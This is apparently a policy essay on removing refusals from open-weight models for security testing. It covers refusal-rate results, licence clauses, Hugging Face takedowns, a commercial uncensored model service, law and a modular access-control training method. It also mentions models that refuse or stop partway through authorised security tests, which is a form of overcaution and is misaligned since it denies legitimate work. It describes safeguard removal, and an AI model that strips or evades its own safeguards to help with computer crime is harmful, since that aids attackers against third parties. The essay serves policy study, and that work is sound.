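Defenders who do not want to depend on anyone else can download an open model and specialise it for security, as the makers of RedSage and Foundation-Sec-8B did. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia formed on 27 July with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies to develop open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity together. Google and OpenAI did not join, although they had publicly supported open-weight models.

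A specialised model keeps working whatever a provider or government decides. But a small firm may only be able to run a small model, and the evidence that existing small models perform well comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from reconstructing 17,000 events.

The remaining route is to remove a model's refusals. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), a paper from the authors' security firm, reports that the open model Kimi K2 can lose refusals mainly in cybersecurity while keeping many others. The cybersecurity refusal rate fell from 100 to 7 per cent on their own test set, but only from 88 to 51 per cent on one compiled from public sources.

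Many defenders could choose a different model instead of removing refusals from one. GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests in CyberDualEval, DeepSeek refused five, and MiMo's ten refusals all came from the hosting company's filter. Defenders who run one of these models themselves have few refusals left to remove. Other open models do refuse, and an agent that stops halfway through an authorised test is of limited use to the tester. The demand for removing refusals is therefore real, but it is narrower than the complaints about closed models suggest, since most of those complaints concern filters that an open model doesn't have.

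The effect on everyone else depends on whether the altered model leaves the security-testing company that made it. A copy kept on the company's own machines adds little to what attackers can get, but anyone can use a published copy, with or without a client's consent. If the company removed only the refusals related to cybersecurity, a published model would still refuse to help with some other crimes, but it would help with computer crime.

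### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

Eight days after Hugging Face described its investigation, a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. PPC Land reported 77 a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 by early August. The signatories include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

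Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and control over one's own data, but two paragraphs cover security. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that when many teams can examine a model, they can find and fix more of its weaknesses. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They accept that nobody can recall released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they don't think a ban is the right response.

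Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed with the letter about access, customers' control and, in part, competition.

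He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely, citing biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

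Amodei rejects the claim that open release always helps defenders more than attackers, but the signatories did not make that claim. They wrote that defenders need comparable models, and the Hugging Face case supports them. Their argument shows only that defenders benefit, and attackers can download the same weights. Amodei's example comes from biology. The balance in computer security may be better for defenders, because software owners can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, and his answer offers no evidence on that point.

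Both sides also have money at stake. Many of the signatories build, host or sell services around open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and would face more competition from free alternatives.

The signatories and Amodei come closest to a practical disagreement on when evidence should count. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the tests done before release. The difference matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them after something goes wrong.

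## How use policies treat refusal removal for authorised security work

Security professionals have to follow the rules that developers, hosting sites and governments have set for using open-weight models. Few of these rules seem to have been written with authorised testing in mind.

Suppose a bank hires a small security firm to test its network. The firm downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals because the model keeps stopping halfway through the work. The firm could keep the altered model on its own machines for this one job, publish the weights for other testers, or sell online access to it. Outside criminal law, the bank's consent makes very little difference to which of these the firm may do.

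### What the licence allows

The easiest licences for the firm are two software licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT. Both let anyone alter, share or sell the work if they keep the copyright notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither restricts how the work is used, so authorised testing needs no exemption. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the company's newest open models use Apache 2.0, with "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development".

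Older Gemma models have much stricter terms. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone who uses, alters or shares one of these models accepts the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters".

It is unclear whether this covers refusal removal. A safety filter is usually separate from the model, whereas refusals come from the model's own weights. The list also concerns what people use Gemma to do, and this item comes under the heading "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". The firm could argue that a test its client paid for is none of these. Google could reply that the policy lists circumvention as such an activity, whatever the reason.

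The policy has no exception for authorised testing. Its ban on sexually explicit content exempts scientific, educational, documentary and artistic purposes, so Google evidently considered exceptions and wrote none for security. Another item forbids generating content for phishing or malware. Testers often send a client's staff a simulated phishing email to see who clicks, so the firm could break the policy by using an unaltered Gemma model to write one.

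The terms also cover any model that someone trains on Gemma's output to make it perform like Gemma. Giving others online access counts as distribution, and anyone who distributes an altered version must bind the recipients to the same list. If Google ends the agreement over a breach, the firm must delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to reach a copy on someone else's computer.

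Meta's use policies for its more recent Llama models forbid people to remove the models' safety measures. OpenRAIL, a family of licences written for AI models, instead lets anyone alter and share the model, but they must pass on a list of forbidden uses, which mostly covers illegal and harmful activity.

| Licence | Alter the model for a client's test | Publish the altered weights | Sell access |
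|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Allowed | Allowed, with the required notices | Allowed |
| Gemma before version 4 | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden, as online access counts as distribution |
| Recent Llama models | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenRAIL | Allowed for uses not on the list | Allowed if the list goes with the weights | Allowed if customers accept the list |

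No one checks in advance whether users comply with these clauses. A developer may notice a published model or an online service, but would rarely learn of a copy that a firm keeps private. The clauses therefore mostly affect people who want to obey them. A criminal won't worry about breaching a contract with a developer such as Google, but a security firm has clients who may ask about its tools. The firm can easily avoid these restrictions by starting from a model with an Apache licence.

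### One researcher's release decisions

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) shows how one researcher applied these rules. Young removed refusals from ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to test whether newer models resist this better than older ones, and found that only some do. The work produced 46 altered models, and Young then had to decide which to release.

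| Starting model | Altered versions | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 5 | Withheld | Google's policy may forbid passing them on |
| OLMo-2-32B | 5 | Available after automatic approval | Young found no altered version by anyone else |
| The other eight | 36 | Public | Other people had already published altered versions |

Young withheld the results for an older Gemma model because of its licence, but published those for an altered Gemma-4-31B because that model has an Apache licence. Gemma-4-31B belongs to a newer family that Google calls its most capable open models, so a rule based on danger would have held it back before the older model.

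Young was cautious about sharing the altered Gemma models. But if the policy's clause covers refusal removal at all, it seems to forbid even attempting it, which Young had already done. Young also published the study's code and configurations, so withholding the weights may comply with Google's terms without making the models very hard to recreate.

The other release decisions depended on whether altered versions were already available. Other people had already published them for nine of the ten starting models, including Gemma-2-27B. Young tested some of these versions for five of the models. For the other four, Young established that altered versions existed but not how often they still refused requests. Young argues that comparable models are available, "not that they are equally effective".

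This version of the three-premise argument lacks most of the second premise, and Young's results show why that premise matters. When Young repeated the procedures on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the share of harmful requests that the altered models refused changed every time, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. One altered version of Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often than the original, yet it would count as prior availability for someone who checked only whether an altered version existed.

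The test also works only once for each starting model. Young found no altered version of OLMo-2-32B, so users need a Hugging Face account and must share their contact details to download Young's versions, though everyone who asks gets access. The next person to alter that model can now cite Young's versions and release their own without these requirements.

There is still a reasonable case for most of these releases. The models are fairly small, and people can already get altered versions of most of them, so one more probably adds little. Young also wanted other researchers to be able to check the results and test defences on the exact models in the study, because rebuilt versions sometimes behaved differently. But Young could have used a better test for deciding what to release. Young had measured how often each altered model refused and how much ability it kept, and could have compared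 each one with the best version already public.

Young also added OpenRAIL's use restrictions to the altered models that had Apache licences. On paper, these models have stricter terms than the originals, but as Young points out, a licence "is not a technical control".

### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

If the firm publishes its model on Hugging Face, it also has to follow the site's content policy. The policy covers what people upload there, so it doesn't affect a firm that keeps its model in-house or a seller that uses its own servers.

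ConductAtlas, a service that monitors platforms' terms, records the policy in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* (May 2026). The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

The word "unauthorized" gives testers some protection under the first ban, because they have permission, but the second ban has no such qualifier. A red team that imitates a criminal gang may need code that behaves much like the gang's, and the policy does not specify whether the client's consent makes that code acceptable.

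The word "designed" is harder to apply. The creator of the automated refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) that it "turns a model into an answering machine". On that view, a model without refusals isn't designed for anything in particular, so the policy allows it. The same weights would break the policy if their maker had altered them to help people break into computer systems. Hugging Face can seldom tell why someone altered a model, so it has to rely largely on the uploader's description.

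According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain by email. Users must also reduce the risk of misuse before they upload material that could help produce child-abuse or pro-terror content, but this requirement doesn't mention hacking.

Hugging Face enforces the policy to some extent. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same person still had other altered models on the site in November, including another version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions to download that one, and its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other people's models also remained, some with descriptions as blunt as the removed model's.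 The makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

The removed model and the one that stayed up shared a maker and a starting model, and the most obvious difference was the name. That would fit a policy based on stated purpose, but such a policy doesn't explain why Hugging Face left up other models that people openly advertise for attacks. The company may act mainly on what it happens to notice or what people report. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating missing safeguards, too many to judge carefully one by one without a clearer rule.

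A clearer rule wouldn't be enough either. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) covers tools for making fake nude images of real people, which plainly violate the policy. Hugging Face had removed some of these tools after earlier investigations, but many others remained on the site.

If Hugging Face enforced the policy by looking at labels, it would penalise honest testers most. It might remove a model that a firm describes as a tool for attacking systems with the owner's consent, but it would leave up the same weights uploaded under a vague name. The firm would then have good reason to say less about what its model is for, which would also make the model harder for defenders and researchers to find.

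Taking down altered models still has some value, even though copies usually survive elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but that this is different from handing out altered models to everyone. WXXI News reports that the creator of the automated tool is already preparing for stricter enforcement by working to keep it available in case hosting sites take down altered models.

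### Selling access to a model without refusals

The start-up Abliteration.ai is an example of the third option. In September 2026, it launched a model built on GLM-5.3 with most of the refusals removed. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company advertises it for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" that other models refuse. Agent testing means checking whether an AI agent, such as a bank's customer service agent, can be tricked into doing something it shouldn't. Fame Systems reports that the company sees strong demand for this.

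The starting model's licence is unlikely to stop this business. Z.AI has published earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which would allow it. If the company had started from an older Gemma model, Google could have treated the service as distribution and ended the company's right to use the model.

A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Neither limit concerns computer crime. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the company is working on preventing violence and offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own restrictions. This layer would help a bank that wants to control what its staff can do, but an attacker would leave it off.

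Nobody verifies that customers have permission to attack their targets. SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks. According to Fame Systems, the company thinks such checks are poor at separating legitimate users from abusive ones. That concern is reasonable, because knowing who a customer is doesn't show whether each target is within an agreed scope. But identity checks also make it possible to hold someone responsible afterwards, and they deter people who want to stay anonymous.

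The company also keeps little of the other evidence. Its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, promises not to retain customers' prompts or the model's answers, and Fame Systems reports that it keeps only operational metadata. This is useful to a tester with a client's confidential data, but after an attack, investigators might learn that an account had been active without learning what its owner had asked for. By contrast, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reserves "adjusted safeguards" for customers in its verification programmes.

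Selling access could be the safest way to share an altered model, because the seller can still close an account or withdraw the model. The seller could also ask for a copy of the signed agreement before a test begins. Abliteration.ai keeps these powers but, from what is known about the service, makes little use of them.

A service like this also helps attackers who lack powerful hardware. Abliteration.ai rents out a much stronger model than the operator in Taiwan whom Acronis investigated could run on his own hardware. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. Small security firms without expensive hardware would also benefit. SC Media notes that some security companies find altered models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

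### What the law covers

The bank's consent matters most in criminal law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Altering a model on one's own machine is not an offence under either act. The British act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for such a crime. That might apply to some people who publish or sell altered models, but a firm that published a general-purpose model for testers would deny that it believed this.

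The United States has few rules about the models themselves. As of September 2026, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Gizmodo. In August the government introduced a voluntary scheme for checking new models from the largest developers before release, but the scheme exempted all open-source models. WXXI News reports that members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of altered models in late April, and that one of them, Andy Ogles, said he was frightened by how readily available the material was. After Abliteration.ai launched its model, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous abilities without any regulation.

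The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes that developers test how well a model's refusals withstand removal before publishing its weights, and that legal obligations extend to companies that run models for customers. The second proposal would cover Abliteration.ai, but not someone who downloads an altered model and runs it at home. Its effect on authorised testers would depend on whether the obligations included a way for them to get access.

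### The European rule on modified models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Someone who alters another company's model may become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a simple criterion based on computing. If C₀ is the computing that went into training the original model and C₁ is the computing used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

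C₁ > C₀ / 3

If the modifier does not know C₀ and can't estimate it, a fixed figure replaces it. For models with systemic risk, the Act's stricter class, the figure is 10²⁵ operations, which is also the amount that normally puts a model in that class. For other general-purpose models it is 10²³. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to meet the duties only for the modification, for example by documenting what changed and which new data they used.

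An ordinary specialisation, such as Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, falls far short of this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Cisco's model has the same number of parameters as the Llama model it started from, so the two can be compared by tokens alone. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens and Cisco added 5.1 billion, or 0.034 per cent. Cisco would have needed about five trillion tokens, nearly 1,000 times as many as it used, to become a provider under this criterion.

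Thomson Reuters' legal model was a much larger project, but its main training run used fewer than 5 × 10²³ operations. That would be more than a third of the computing used to train Qwen3.5 only if Qwen3.5 had taken fewer than 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Refusal removal uses so little computing that it would fall far below that threshold for any model of a useful size.

The criterion is useful because compute is easier to measure than danger, and because a hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes shouldn't have to take on the duties of a large AI company. But compute is a poor guide to how much someone has improved a narrow ability. C₁ falls as specialisation takes less compute, and stronger starting models usually have a higher C₀. Both changes put modifiers further below the threshold, even as the models they can produce become more capable.

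The criterion also doesn't depend on permission, so a security firm and a criminal who make the same change with the same amount of computing are treated alike. In practice, neither becomes a provider, which leaves the original developer largely responsible for what others may do with an open model.

### Building access control into the model

Licences and policies depend on people obeying them or on someone noticing when they don't. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues proposed a technical alternative in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Under their method, a developer decides during pre-training which abilities it will later be able to switch off.

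Their method gives each layer of the network a large core and several small modules, one for each dual-use subject. For an input x, this part of the layer produces

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

where E₁ is the core and the other terms are the modules. Each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. The arrangement resembles the gates in Local Support Learning, except that here the developer sets the switches for each customer.

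The hard part is keeping specialised knowledge out of the core. When the training text is about virology, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the core, so most of the specialised knowledge should end up in the module. With ordinary text, training always adjusts the core and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

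A developer could get a similar result by filtering the training data, but would then have to train a separate model for every combination of abilities it wanted to offer. This method needs only one training run, which cut the amount of training to a fifth in an experiment with five combinations.

Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. They first tried the method on a very small model trained on children's stories, where each module held one topic. In one example, a topic whose module was on scored 0.99. A topic whose module was off scored 0.61, and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.65 on that topic. Performance on ordinary stories fell slightly, to 0.94.

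They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and computer code, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. The method again removed abilities about as well as filtering did. It still worked when they labelled only part of the dual-use text, while filtering worked much less well. This matters because no developer can label everything in a huge collection of web pages. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a subject grew with model size.

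A developer could use this to publish the model without the security module and give the full version only to firms, such as the bank's testers, whose identity and contracts it had checked. The testers might then have far less need to remove refusals, because the developer could train the full version to help them. Anyone who removed refusals from the public version would get a model that complied with requests for security work but was much less capable of doing it.

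This would work less neatly in security than in virology. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, but the core's training data included ordinary code, which also helps a model find flaws. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can break into a system.

The modules would also need protection. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has about 49 million parameters, so a leaked module would be a small file that anyone with the public version could use to restore the missing ability. A developer could avoid this risk by keeping the full version on its own servers, but testers would then lose the privacy and independence that make them want open models.

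Someone could also restore the ability by specialising the public version. Roland and colleagues tested this with about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject, and the model resisted roughly as well as one trained on filtered data. The makers of MiST used nearly 1,900 times that amount of security text. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped adversary would recover part of the ability, even from a model that was never trained on the text that was filtered out.
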